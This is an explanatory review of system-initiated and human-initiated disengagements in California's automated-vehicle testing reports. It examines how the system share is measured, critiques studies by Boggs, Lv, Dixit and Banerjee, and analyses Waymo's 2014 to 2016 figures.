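# Who takes over in automated driving: system-initiated and human-initiated disengagements as systems mature

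## Disengagements, initiators and two ways to measure a shift

A disengagement is the end of automated mode during a drive, when the car returns to manual driving. Either the automation starts it, usually because it detected a fault or reached a limit, or a person starts it by taking control. For more than a decade, California collected reports of both kinds from companies testing automated cars on its roads. Researchers have used those reports to study which kind is more common and whether the balance shifts as a system matures.

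In the cars that the parts supplier Delphi tested there in 2014 and 2015, any hardware failure, such as a damaged sensor, set off a buzzer. *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) reports that the operator sat with one hand on the steering wheel and the other on a switch on the centre console. Pressing the switch cut the power to the automated throttle, steering, brakes and shifter, and the operator then drove manually. When the operator pressed the switch in response to the buzzer, the disengagement was system-initiated.

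A disengagement is human-initiated when the driver, rather than the car, ends automated mode. A car that fails to register that it should give way will not sound a warning, but a test driver who sees the problem coming will brake. The Drive described one such failure among the mishaps reported by General Motors' Cruise division, in which the car did not yield to another vehicle that was trying to enter a lane. In Nissan's test cars, pressing the brake was enough to end automated mode, and one Nissan driver did this after feeling that the car was slowing too late.

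System-initiated and human-initiated disengagements both end with a person driving, but their timing partly distinguishes them. Nissan logged the time from alert to takeover as under one second for almost all system failures and as zero whenever the driver overrode the car, presumably because there was no alert to measure from. Lv and colleagues call the two kinds passive and active disengagements, while Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call them automatic and manual.

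The initiator of a disengagement also differs from its cause. In one Nissan case, the recognition system lost track of the vehicle ahead and automated mode ended, which counts as system-initiated. In another, the car did not recognise a stopped vehicle ahead and failed to slow down, so the driver stepped in, which counts as human-initiated. Both cars failed to perceive the vehicle in front, but the initiators differ because the automation detected its own failure only in the first case.

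### Who watches the road and who responds

Whether a person can act first depends on how the driver and the car divide the work. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, describes that division in six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, the driver is responsible for the whole driving task and must watch the road and respond to whatever happens on it, even though a Level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time.

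According to California Highway Patrol's *Interaction with SAE Level 3 Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a bulletin for police officers, the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car need not monitor the road or the system and may watch a video, but must take over when the system prompts them to. If they do not respond, the car slows to a stop in its lane and switches on its hazard lights. Engineers call this kind of stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must reach this condition without help from anyone in the car.

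*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. At Levels 3 and 4, they can do so only in certain conditions. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for.

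These duties strongly affect whether the human or the car initiates a disengagement. An attentive Level 2 driver will often act before the car does, while a Level 3 user who is watching a film usually will not. A difference between two groups of cars in the share of human-initiated disengagements may therefore reflect only their levels of automation.

A test driver has to monitor the car and be able to take control immediately, whatever level of automation the company is aiming for, so either the driver or the system can initiate a disengagement at any moment. Lv and colleagues treat the technology in the California reports as Level 2 because the takeovers were immediate.

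### What California counted

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report only some disengagements. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a company had to report a deactivation of automated mode when a failure of the technology was detected, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For driverless cars, it had to report a deactivation if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* covers the new rules in 2026, which replaced these reports with reports of system failures that affect the driving task. The data on initiators come from the older scheme.

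The reporting form sorts events by initiator, which the legal definition does not do because it does not specify who has to detect a failure. California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021) has one row per event, with the date, the vehicle, the type of road, a free-text description of the facts, and the initiator. The options for initiator are the automated system, the test driver, a remote operator and a passenger.

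Three of those four are people and count as human initiators. In practice, the test driver initiates nearly all human-initiated disengagements. Khan and colleagues summarise a study of 5,731 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, of which remote operators initiated two. A remote operator can also become involved after a disengagement. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) deals with cars that have stopped in a minimal risk condition and wait for someone outside the vehicle to resolve the problem. If the system brought the car to that stop, the disengagement is system-initiated, even if a person then does all the driving.

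Some events look like disengagements but belong in neither count. A company may switch the automation off to validate a new feature, a driver may switch it off on arriving at the depot, or a car may hand back control at the edge of its mapped area, as designed. Counts that included these events would mostly reflect test schedules and route planning. The 2014 to 2018 study therefore removed planned tests, events in parking facilities and events outside the ODD, along with events with an unknown cause or initiator.

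Lv and colleagues include weather among the causes of system-initiated disengagements, so they would count a controller shutting off in heavy rain. A researcher who regards heavy rain as outside that car's ODD would exclude the same event. Neither choice is wrong, but the two researchers will report different balances of system-initiated and human-initiated disengagements from the same records.

Each company also had its own idea of which test-driver takeovers it needed to report, as Khan and colleagues point out. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened and left out the cases in which nothing bad would have followed.

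### System share and disengagement rate

Let $S$ be the number of system-initiated disengagements over some stretch of driving and $H$ the number of human-initiated ones. The system share is

$$\text{system share} = \frac{S}{S+H}$$

and it leaves out events whose initiator is unknown. The disengagement rate divides by distance instead. Over $M$ miles in automated mode, the system-initiated rate is $S/M$, the human-initiated rate is $H/M$, and the total rate is $(S+H)/M$.

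Distance cancels out of the share. One can rewrite it as $1/(1+H/S)$, which depends only on the ratio of human-initiated to system-initiated events. The share therefore rises whenever $H$ falls by a larger proportion than $S$, however much both have fallen. An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge:

| Per 10,000 automated miles | Early | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System-initiated ($S$) | 20 | 10 |
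| Human-initiated ($H$) | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 30 |
| System share | 20% | 33% |

The system hands back control half as often as before, and the driver steps in a quarter as often, so the share in the bottom row rises even though both rates have fallen. If $H$ had instead stayed at 80 while $S$ doubled from 20 to 40, the share would also have risen from 20% to 33%, but the system would be handing back control more often. The share should therefore be reported with both rates, because a rise in the share alone doesn't show whether the system hands back control more or less often.

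Chance also affects these shares. If each period included only 10,000 miles of driving and each disengagement were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 13% to 29% for the early share and about 19% to 51% for the later one, which overlap considerably. The systems that have improved most have few disengagements, so their shares are the hardest to estimate precisely.

The share is also sensitive to reporting habits. If the company omitted ten of the twenty human interventions in the later column because it judged them harmless, its share would rise from 33% to 50% without any change to the car. A filter like Waymo's also raises the share, because it removes interventions by drivers but keeps the system's own alerts.

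Another difficulty is that a disengagement counts toward $S$ or $H$ depending on whether the car or the driver acts first, and a driver's takeover prevents us from seeing what the car would have done next. The interview study *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) collects several such accounts, including one from a Tesla user who said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened." If the driver had waited a second longer, the car might have raised an alert, which would have moved the event from $H$ to $S$, or it might have handled the situation without any disengagement.

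If engineers make the automation quicker to raise an alert, some disengagements that drivers used to initiate will become system-initiated. Bloomfield and colleagues list the alert threshold, the roads, the drivers and the reporting practice among the things that can change disengagement figures.

Neither measure is a measure of safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily, and that neither the car nor the driver recognises some dangerous situations. These unrecognised situations are missing from both $S$ and $H$.

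### What to count as maturity

Whether the share rises as a system matures depends on how one measures maturity. Most studies have to use months of testing or accumulated automated miles as a proxy, and the two can differ greatly. Between September 2014 and November 2015, Google's cars drove 424,331 automated miles on California's public roads and Bosch's drove 935. Both programmes had aged by the same number of months, but Google's had added about 450 times as many miles.

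Miles are probably the better guide to how much a company has had the chance to learn. But a large fleet can accumulate many miles in a few weeks without any change to its software, and a small team can rewrite its software between short drives. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by Banerjee and co-authors that disengagements per mile fell as cumulative miles grew over three years, but they warn that a downward trend does not mean every update is an improvement. A single update can make a car less reliable, and a forecast based on past miles will miss this until failures start to occur.

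Software version would be the more direct measure, since it identifies what is supposed to be maturing. Bloomfield and colleagues insist that all the test miles behind a reliability claim come from the same version. The California form has no field for the version. Its only data on exposure are each vehicle's monthly automated miles, which it does not divide by type of road, though it does record the type of road for each disengagement. A fleet that moved from crowded streets to freeways could therefore appear to have matured when its driving conditions had only become easier.

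Lv and colleagues instead measure maturity by miles per disengagement, the inverse of the total rate, with 2,000 miles as the line between an early and an advanced stage. This is reasonable for comparing companies, but it is nearly circular for studying how disengagements change with maturity, because the measure of maturity is itself calculated from disengagements.

They also suggest that the type of disengagement indicates a system's stage of development. In their view, system-initiated disengagements reflect basic faults that developers fix early, while human-initiated ones reflect harder problems that remain. If they are right, the share of disengagements initiated by the system should fall as the system matures. Testing this prediction requires a measure of maturity that does not depend on whether the system or a human initiated the disengagements.

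### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's expectation that the automation will handle the situation. Reliance is acting on that expectation, which in a car means leaving the automation in control. The distinction matters because disengagement reports record only behaviour. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) finds that test drivers initiated more than 80% of disengagements, and attributes these takeovers to discomfort with the car's manoeuvres or to precaution due to insufficient trust. This explanation is plausible, and Tesla users have described taking over for the same reasons, but the initiator field in a report cannot confirm it.

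Instructions can cause a driver's reliance on the automation to differ from their trust in it. Khan and colleagues note that companies told their test drivers to disengage whenever they had any doubt. A driver following that rule may be nearly certain that the car will cope and still take over, so reliance stays low while trust is high. Conversely, a driver who has not seen a hazard leaves the automation in control without having formed any expectation about whether it will cope with that hazard. Trust can still affect who acts first, since a driver who expects the car to cope may give it more time, but a longer wait before a takeover is not by itself evidence of greater trust.

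## The study that found the system share rising with maturity

Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, found that the probability that the automation had started a given disengagement rose slightly as testing went on in California. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that system-initiated disengagements mostly reflect basic faults that developers fix early, which would make the system share fall over the life of a testing programme. Boggs and colleagues analysed only 5,731 of the nearly 160,000 disengagements in California's reports, so their choice of which to exclude matters about as much as how they modelled the rest.

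### From 159,840 disengagements to 5,731

Boggs and colleagues began with the 159,840 disengagements that companies reported to California for September 2014 to November 2018. The cars drove 3,669,472 automated miles in that time, or about 23 miles per disengagement. The researchers sorted the disengagements into six groups: control; perception; planning; hardware and software; the environment and other road users; and "operator takeover".

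That last group shows only that a person ended automated mode, not why. Two testers used it for all their human-initiated disengagements but gave a technical cause for each system-initiated one. According to Khan and colleagues, Boggs and her co-authors therefore dropped about 147,000 records from these two testers, 92% of the total.

They had a good statistical reason to exclude those records. In them, "operator takeover" always means that a person initiated the disengagement, and any other cause always means that the system did. A model that estimates how the cause affects the odds of each initiator cannot produce a finite estimate for such a perfect relationship, because its fit keeps improving as the coefficient grows. Statisticians call this problem separation. Keeping the records would also have made every technical cause look like a strong predictor of system initiation, when the pattern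 only reflected how two companies filled in a form.

Still, dropping the 147,000 records means that the results describe only the other companies. Khan and colleagues do not give the split between human and system initiation in those records, which would largely determine the overall split if they were included. If people had initiated 95% of them, the human share across both sets of records would be about 94%, but if people had initiated 30%, it would be about 32%. The 75% that Boggs and colleagues found in their sample therefore can't be used as an estimate for California as a whole.

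The figure of one disengagement every 23 miles is just as fragile. Without the two testers' records, about 12,800 disengagements remain, or one every 286 miles if one keeps all the mileage. (The two testers' own miles should come out too, which would bring that number down somewhat.)

Five smaller exclusions then removed about 7,100 more records, over half of what was left:

- Planned tests of new features. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, note that earlier researchers treated planned disengagements as a third type, in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault. Such faults can trigger system-initiated disengagements, so leaving them in could have inflated the system share.
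- Disengagements in parking facilities. This probably has little effect on the share, but it limits the results to public roads.
- Disengagements outside the ODD. Cars often initiate these themselves, so this exclusion probably lowers the system share. It may also affect the trend. A company that widens its ODD should see fewer of these events, and leaving them in could have made the share fall with maturity.
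- Disengagements whose cause the company could not determine. The model uses the cause as an explanatory variable, so these records could not enter it. The direction of any bias is unclear, since a vague unease on the driver's part and an unexplained shutdown would both end up here.
- Disengagements whose initiator was unclear. These records lack the outcome that the model is supposed to predict.

 

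The last exclusion matters most for the maturity finding because it affects the early years more. Song and colleagues report that before 2018 some companies did not clearly distinguish the two kinds of initiation, so the early part of the sample over-represents the companies that did. If those companies had low system shares, the share would appear to rise as others improved their record-keeping, even if the cars had not changed.

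People initiated 75% of the remaining 5,731 disengagements, or about 4,300, and the system initiated about 1,430. Song and colleagues give the human share in this study as 25%, but they almost certainly swapped the two shares. Boggs and colleagues state in their highlights that human-initiated disengagements are more likely than system-initiated ones, and Khan and colleagues also put the human share at 75%.

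### How the model works

The model is a random-parameter binary logit. Its outcome is 1 if the automation initiated the disengagement and 0 if a person did. Every observation is a disengagement, so the model excludes miles driven without one.

Let $P_i$ be the probability that the system initiated disengagement $i$. A logit works with the odds, $P_i/(1-P_i)$, because a straight-line equation for the probability itself could produce values below 0 or above 1. At a system share of 25%, the odds are 0.25/0.75, or one to three. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, so it can stand on the left of an ordinary linear equation. With the variables that Boggs and colleagues name in their abstract, a simple version is

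$$\ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}=\beta_0+\beta_M M_i+\beta_C C_i+\beta_R R_i$$

where $M_i$ is the maturity of the system in months of testing, $C_i$ stands for the cause and $R_i$ for the type of road. Cause and road type are categories, so each enters as a set of yes-or-no variables that the model compares with a reference category. A positive $\beta_M$ means that the odds of system initiation rise with each month when cause and road type stay the same. One more month multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_M}$.

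An ordinary logit would use one value of $\beta_M$ for all 5,731 cases. But two disengagements with the same month, cause and road type can still differ in traffic, software version and the patience of the driver, none of which has its own field on the California form. A random-parameter model allows for this by letting some coefficients vary between observations. Stata's *cmmixlogit*, a manual entry for the Stata statistics package, gives "mixed logit" as another name for this family of models. If the months coefficient is one of those that vary, and if it follows a normal distribution, then

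$$\beta_{M,i}=b_M+s_M z_i$$

where $z_i$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The researcher doesn't estimate thousands of separate coefficients, only the average $b_M$ and the spread $s_M$. Since nobody observes $z_i$, the software tries many random values for each case, averages the resulting probabilities, and searches for the $b_M$ and $s_M$ that make the recorded initiators most likely.

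If the average and the spread were both 0.01, the coefficient would be positive for about 84% of disengagements and negative for the other 16%. Maturity would then make system initiation more likely in most situations and less likely in some, and the positive average alone would not show the exceptions.

### How large a "marginal" increase could be

Boggs and colleagues write in their abstract that the probability of system initiation "marginally increases" as testing maturity advances in months. In ordinary English, this means the increase is small. But an increase that is small per month may not be small over four years, as a calculation with invented coefficients shows.

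If the probability that the system initiates a disengagement starts at 25% and the coefficient is 0.01 per month, the log-odds start at $\ln(1/3)$, or about −1.099. Over twelve months they rise by 0.12 to −0.979. The odds are then $e^{-0.979}$, about 0.376, and the probability is 0.376/1.376, or 27.3%. Out of 1,000 disengagements, the system would initiate 273 instead of 250.

| Assumed coefficient per month | Start | After 1 month | After 12 months | After 48 months |
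| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 0.01 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 27.3% | 35.0% |

The monthly change in both rows is small enough to call marginal. Over four years, the first barely changes the split between system-initiated and human-initiated disengagements, but the second raises the system-initiated share from a quarter to more than a third.

The result also depends on whether the months run from the start of each company's testing or from the start of California's programme. Song and colleagues paraphrase the finding as more automatic initiations "as time progressed month by month", which seems to mean calendar time. If so, a company that began testing in 2018 would count as mature from its first day.

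Whichever way maturity is measured, the mix of companies changes as it increases. Imagine two companies with equal numbers of disengagements, one with a system share of 40% and the other with 10%. Their combined share is 25%. If the second company stops testing, the share rises to 40%, although neither company's cars have changed. Random parameters alone do not remove this problem, because they allow for differences between observations without tying those differences to particular companies. Records from a single company avoid it, and at Waymo the system share fell with maturity.

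*Safety testing for connected and automated vehicles* (Chakraborty and Khattak, 2024), a later study from Khattak's group, suggests that such grouping matters. It models 5,259 disengagements as panel data, meaning repeated observations of the same units. About 41% of the variation that the explanatory variables left unexplained was between units rather than within them. Disengagements from the same unit resembled one another, so a model that treats them as independent will tend to overstate the precision of its estimates.

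### A rising probability and a falling share

Boggs and colleagues estimated the effect of maturity with cause and road type held constant. The raw share of system-initiated disengagements could still fall if maturity also changes which faults occur.

The share of disengagements that the system initiates can fall even as the system becomes more likely to act first on each kind of fault. Suppose that early in testing, 50 of every 100 disengagements come from hardware and software faults and 50 from perception faults. The system initiates 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, so its share is 35% (30 plus 5). Later, developers have fixed most of the hardware and software faults, which now cause only 20 of every 100 disengagements. The system initiates 65% of those and 12.5% of the 80 caused by perception faults, so its share has fallen to 23% (13 plus 10).

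So Boggs and colleagues' finding does not refute Lv and colleagues. Developers may well fix the faults that cars detect most easily, as Lv and colleagues propose, which would lower the system-initiated share. At the same time, cars may become more likely to initiate the disengagement for any given kind of fault, which would raise it. *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* (2023), an article by the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, describes an analysis of the 2014 to 2019 reports in which system-initiated disengagements decreased with time and mileage while manual ones rose slightly. Differences in sample and measure could explain some of the disagreement, but the sign of the maturity coefficient does not show whether the overall share rose.

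Boggs and colleagues do not explain the maturity effect or mention trust in the abstract or highlights of their paper. Song and colleagues mention test operators' trust in their review, but they take that idea from other studies. It would be a mistake to cite Boggs and colleagues as evidence that drivers intervened less because they trusted the cars more.

Ageing hardware could also explain the rising system share. In Chakraborty and Khattak's model, the probability of system initiation was 7.6 percentage points higher for vehicles two to four years old than for newer ones, and 8.9 points higher for vehicles five years or older. They attribute this partly to wear and tear. A test fleet that keeps the same cars gets older as its software improves, so the number of months of testing could reflect worn parts as well as better engineering. This is only a conjecture about the earlier sample, but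 if it is right, the system share would rise without any change in the drivers.

### Which faults the system acts on first

Planning problems accounted for 35% of the 5,731 disengagements, hardware and software for 26%, perception for 21%, the environment and other road users for 12%, and control for 7%. Song and colleagues attribute the four technical categories, 89% of the disengagements, to the system, but the system initiated only a quarter of them. So in most cases, something was wrong with the car's driving and a person ended automated mode.

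Boggs and colleagues found that hardware and software problems and planning problems were associated with system-initiated disengagements. The first association is easy to understand because the hardware and software category includes communications faults and system health problems, which a car can check for internally and a driver often cannot see. The association with planning is less obvious, since a driver can see a car choose a bad path, but that category also includes "planner not ready", which the software can detect directly. Song and colleagues report that in the Boggs study, problems with the environment or other road users also raised the probability of system initiation, a result missing from the study's abstract.

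*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that planning accounted for 41% of "ADS disengagements" in Boggs and colleagues' study, while Khan and colleagues' summary gives 35%. The figures could both be right if the 41% covers only disengagements that the ADS initiated. The system would then have initiated about 590 of roughly 2,000 planning disengagements, or 29%, compared with about 23% of disengagements from all other causes combined. This would fit the reported association, but the survey does not say that its figure is limited to system-initiated disengagements.

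The later model from Khattak's group gives the same result for hardware and software problems but a different one for planning problems. Compared with control problems, hardware and software problems raised the probability that the system initiated the disengagement by 61 percentage points. The coefficient of 5.32 corresponds to odds about 200 times as high, so the stated cause nearly identifies the initiator, as it did in the 147,000 records that Boggs and colleagues dropped. Planning and prediction problems lowered the probability by 11 percentage points.

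The two studies may disagree partly because they grouped causes differently. Boggs and colleagues counted localisation, the car's estimate of its own position, under planning. The later study grouped localisation with mapping, and planning with prediction, the car's forecast of what other road users will do. A driver may notice a wrong forecast well before the car does. Both studies relied on free-text descriptions that the companies wrote without a standard list of causes.

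### The conflict over road type

The highlights and abstract of Boggs and colleagues' paper contradict each other on how road type affects who initiates a disengagement. According to the highlights, system-initiated disengagements are more likely on streets and roads than on high-speed facilities, but according to the abstract, the system is less likely to be the initiator on streets and roads than on freeways and interstates.

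The abstract and the highlights may describe different quantities. If the system initiated 400 of 1,000 disengagements on freeways and 800 of 4,000 on streets, most system-initiated disengagements would have happened on streets, as the highlights might mean. But the system would have initiated a larger share of disengagements on freeways (40%) than on streets (20%), as in the abstract. The abstract's version is closer to what a logit estimates. The highlights could also contain a mistake, and the conflict remains open.

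Chakraborty and Khattak's results do not resolve it. For hatchbacks and sedans, the probability that the system initiated the disengagement was 10 percentage points higher on local streets than on freeways, which matches the highlights. For SUVs and vans, the probability hardly differed between the two road types. Compared with sedans on freeways, it was 12.8 points higher for SUVs and vans on freeways and 13.4 points higher for those on local streets.

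The conflict between the abstract and the highlights matters little for the maturity effect, because the model includes road type as a separate variable. If companies moved from freeways to city streets as their cars improved, the months coefficient should largely exclude the effect of that move, whether it raised or lowered the system share. The conflict matters much more for raw shares, because a move to city streets would lower the system share according to the abstract but might raise it according to the highlights.

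### Fewer disengagements, more of them system-initiated

The logit model cannot show whether disengagements became rarer, because its data include only disengagements. In her doctoral dissertation, *Harnessing Crash and Disengagement Data to Analyze the Safety Performances*, Boggs (2019) analyzed frequency separately and assessed the effect of time on it for each manufacturer.

In *Exploratory Investigation of Disengagements and Crashes in Autonomous Vehicles Under Mixed Traffic*, Khattak, Fontaine and Smith studied how often cars disengaged, together with crashes. They used a nested logit, a model that groups related outcomes, with three outcomes: a disengagement with a crash, a disengagement without a crash, and a crash without a disengagement. They also fitted switching models, which let the factors behind a crash differ depending on whether the car had disengaged and allow for unobserved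 conditions that affect both disengagements and crashes. They found that cars disengaged less often as the technology matured, with a marginal effect of an 8% decrease.

The direction of this result is more useful here than the 8% figure. All three outcomes in the nested logit are events, so an effect from that model would describe how likely an event was to involve a disengagement, not how many disengagements occurred per mile. The sample also seems to have been small. DEKRA describes a University of Virginia paper on the same subject, apparently this one, with 770 disengagements and 124 crashes.

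Both findings can be true, because Khattak, Fontaine and Smith did not need to separate the two initiators to reach their result, and Boggs and colleagues did not need to count miles to reach theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that the 8% were a fall in the rate per mile, from 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles to 9.2, and that the system share rose from 25% to 27.3% over the same period. System-initiated disengagements would barely change, going from 2.50 to 2.51 per 1,000 miles. Human-initiated ones would fall from 7.5 to 6.7, or by about 11%, which would account for the whole improvement.

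With an 8% fall in the total, cars hand back control more often per mile than before if the system share is above about 27.2%, and less often if it is below that. After four years, the system share is 26.8% in one row of the earlier table and 35.0% in the other, so a "marginal" monthly increase is compatible with either outcome.

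## Google and Waymo's test fleet, 2014 to 2019

Google's self-driving project, which became a separate company called Waymo in December 2016, filed reports from the first year of California's scheme. Because these records cover a single company, a changing mix of companies cannot explain their trends. The share of disengagements initiated by the system fell from 80% in the first report to about 35% in the second, whereas Boggs and colleagues found a slight rise across companies.

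### The first report and its simulation filter

Google's first report covers the period from 24 September 2014 to 30 November 2015, when its cars drove 424,331 automated miles on California's public roads. According to Automotive Fleet's *Google's Self-Driving Software Still Learning* (2016), the software detected a failure and handed over control 272 times, and test drivers took over for safety 69 times. The system therefore initiated 80% of the 341 disengagements.

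The software ran thousands of checks on itself every second and alerted the driver with a sound and a visual signal when it detected a failure. Most of these failures were breaks in communication between the main and back-up driving systems, odd readings from the accelerometers or GPS, or anomalies in the monitoring of steering and braking. A driver was unlikely to notice a fault such as a broken wire before the software detected it.

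Google told its drivers to take control as often as they felt necessary, including for a more comfortable ride. Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016) explains how engineers decided which of these takeovers mattered for safety. The car recorded what led up to each takeover, and engineers replayed the event in a simulator, which predicted what the car would have done without the driver and how nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would have moved. They could also create thousands of variations by changing the speeds, angles and timing. Google reported a takeover only if it judged that safe operation had required one.

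In 13 of the 69 reported takeovers, the simulation predicted that the car would have hit something. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the other 56 as safety-critical because they involved perceiving traffic lights, yielding to pedestrians and cyclists, or violating traffic law. All 13 predicted collisions came before April 2015, and the cars drove more than 230,000 miles from April to November without another predicted collision.

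The system share depends heavily on where the engineers set the bar:

| Driver takeovers counted | Human-initiated | System-initiated | System share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only those with a predicted collision | 13 | 272 | 95% |
| All those Google reported | 69 | 272 | 80% |
| All takeovers, if Google reported one in ten | 690 | 272 | 28% |

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the true fraction may well have been smaller. Waymo wrote in its 2016 report that its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons.

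The simulation filter raised the system share, but Google also lowered it by leaving out handovers by the software that did not involve a "failure", such as those for minor anomalies that engineers wanted to monitor. If there had been 2,000 such handovers alongside the 690 takeovers in the table's last row, the system share of all disengagements would have been 77%. The 80% figure therefore describes the events that Google considered relevant to safety, and the system share of all disengagements could have been much lower or about the same.

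### The fall from 80% to about 35%

From December 2015 to November 2016, the cars drove 635,868 automated miles with 124 reported disengagements. Waymo reported 0.07 detected failures per 1,000 miles, down from 0.64, and 0.13 driver takeovers per 1,000 miles, down from 0.16. Allowing for rounding, these rates imply that the system initiated 42 to 44 of the 124 disengagements, or about 35%.

The system-initiated rate fell by 89%, but the human-initiated rate fell by only 19%. The drop in system-initiated disengagements accounted for about 94% of the improvement in the total rate. This fits Lv and colleagues' view that developers fix basic faults early. The system-initiated rate was already falling during the first reporting period, from one detected failure every 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to one every 5,318 miles in the last quarter of 2015.

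Chance can't explain a drop this large. Treating the disengagements as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about 75% to 84% for the first share and 26% to 43% for the second. A change of roads probably doesn't explain it either, since the cars drove mostly on suburban streets around Mountain View in both periods.

A change in what Waymo counted as a failure is harder to rule out. Its engineers set the thresholds at which the software handed over control, and they also distinguished failures from minor anomalies. If they had reclassified some kinds of failure as minor anomalies, the reported failure rate would have fallen without any repair to the cars. Repairs probably account for most of the 89% fall, but the totals alone cannot prove it.

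The system-initiated share did not fall steadily, either. It roughly doubled within the year, from a little over 20% in December to June (about 10 of 47 disengagements) to a little over 40% in July to November (about 33 of 77), based on the list of individual events at the end of the 2016 report. The system-initiated rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.09 per 1,000 miles, while the human-initiated rate hardly changed.

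Splitting the year at July, where the counts jump, exaggerates the contrast. Waymo also attributed the detected failures to a "software discrepancy", so one recurring bug could have caused many of the later ones. Even so, a study of only the year from December 2015 would have found the share rising, although the share for the whole year was less than half that in the previous report.

### Why another study found an even split

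*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed disengagements from September 2014 to November 2016, the period covered by Google's first two reports. It classified 50.32% of Waymo's disengagements as automatic and 49.67% as manual. Song and colleagues later restated this as a roughly even split.

The longer period explains part of the difference from 80%. The first report counted 272 system-initiated and 69 human-initiated disengagements. Adding about 43 system-initiated and 81 human-initiated disengagements from 2016 brings the totals to about 315 and 150, and the system share to 68%. The remaining gap is 18 percentage points.

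The percentages in Banerjee and colleagues' table would fit 234 system-initiated and 231 human-initiated disengagements, which add up to Waymo's total of 465. Waymo's own labels would match those counts only if about 80 disengagements were moved from system-initiated to human-initiated. The researchers converted scanned reports to text and classified causes by keyword, so errors or different classification rules could have changed who was recorded as initiating some disengagements. They might also have averaged over cars or months instead of counting every disengagement equally. For example, averaging the shares in the two annual reports gives a system-initiated share of 57%.

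Their classification of causes is also hard to reconcile with Waymo's description of its failures. They attributed 36% of Waymo's 465 disengagements, or about 169, to hardware and software faults in the computing system, and the rest to perception, planning or control. If Waymo's software initiated 315 disengagements, perception, planning or control problems must have caused at least 146 of those. But Waymo wrote that the main triggers were communication failures, odd sensor readings and anomalies in monitoring. A keyword search can infer little about the cause from a label like "software discrepancy".

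The better estimate of the share across both reports is 68%, because it comes directly from Waymo's labels. It doesn't represent either period well, since the share was 80% in one and about 35% in the other.

### Do system failures make drivers take over?

Dixit and colleagues used California's first year of reports to study trust. They reasoned that drivers judge a car partly by how often it fails, so more system-initiated disengagements should lower trust and lead drivers to take over more often. The monthly rates of system-initiated and human-initiated disengagements per automated mile had a correlation of 0.73.

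Dixit and colleagues then calculated cumulative rates to represent a driver's accumulated experience, dividing all disengagements up to each month by all miles up to that month. With these rates, the correlation rose to 0.82. Both this correlation and the earlier one had p-values below 0.01. Because drivers choose when to make manual disengagements, they concluded that the relationship was mainly due to trust.

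The correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion. Only two companies, Google and Mercedes-Benz, contributed data on both kinds of disengagement, and their rates were hundreds of times apart. Dixit and colleagues give averages of 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Google and 980 for Mercedes-Benz. (Google's annual totals give 0.80, so the 1.1 is probably an average of monthly rates. The Mercedes-Benz figure also varies by source: the totals that Consumer Watchdog, a California non-profit, published work out at about 720, and those in Banerjee and colleagues' table at about 590.)

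Two companies that far apart can produce a strong correlation even if neither shows any relationship between the two rates. Suppose that Google's monthly rates are all close to zero. Mercedes-Benz's average 0.5 per mile for each kind of disengagement, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its system-initiated rate in a month says nothing about its human-initiated rate. With equal numbers of months from each company, the variance between the companies is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ and the average variance within them is $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$. The correlation across all the months is then

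$$r = \frac{0.0625}{0.0625+0.02} \approx 0.76$$

which is slightly higher than the 0.73 that Dixit and colleagues found. The whole correlation in this example comes from Mercedes-Benz having a less reliable car than Google.

The paper's analysis of accidents illustrates the problem. Monthly accidents and automated miles had a correlation of 0.73 across the companies, but only 0.49 for Google alone. The paper doesn't report a correlation for each company's disengagements, which would have been a much better test of the trust explanation.

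The higher correlation for the cumulative rates adds little evidence. Each month's cumulative rate includes all the earlier months, so consecutive values are similar by construction, but a standard p-value is calculated as if they were independent. Both rates are also divided by the same number of miles. If some faults occur when the car starts up and some takeovers happen once per trip, however far the car drives, both will have high rates per mile in a month with few miles, even if drivers are not reacting to the faults.

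Better software could also lower both rates within a single company. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies software reliability growth models to disengagements per mile. In these models, each fault has some chance of causing a failure while the system is running, and engineers try to fix the fault after it does. The models use the times between failures to estimate how quickly reliability is improving. If repairs removed a tenth of the faults behind each kind of disengagement every month, the two rates would be perfectly correlated even if drivers' trust in the car stayed the same.

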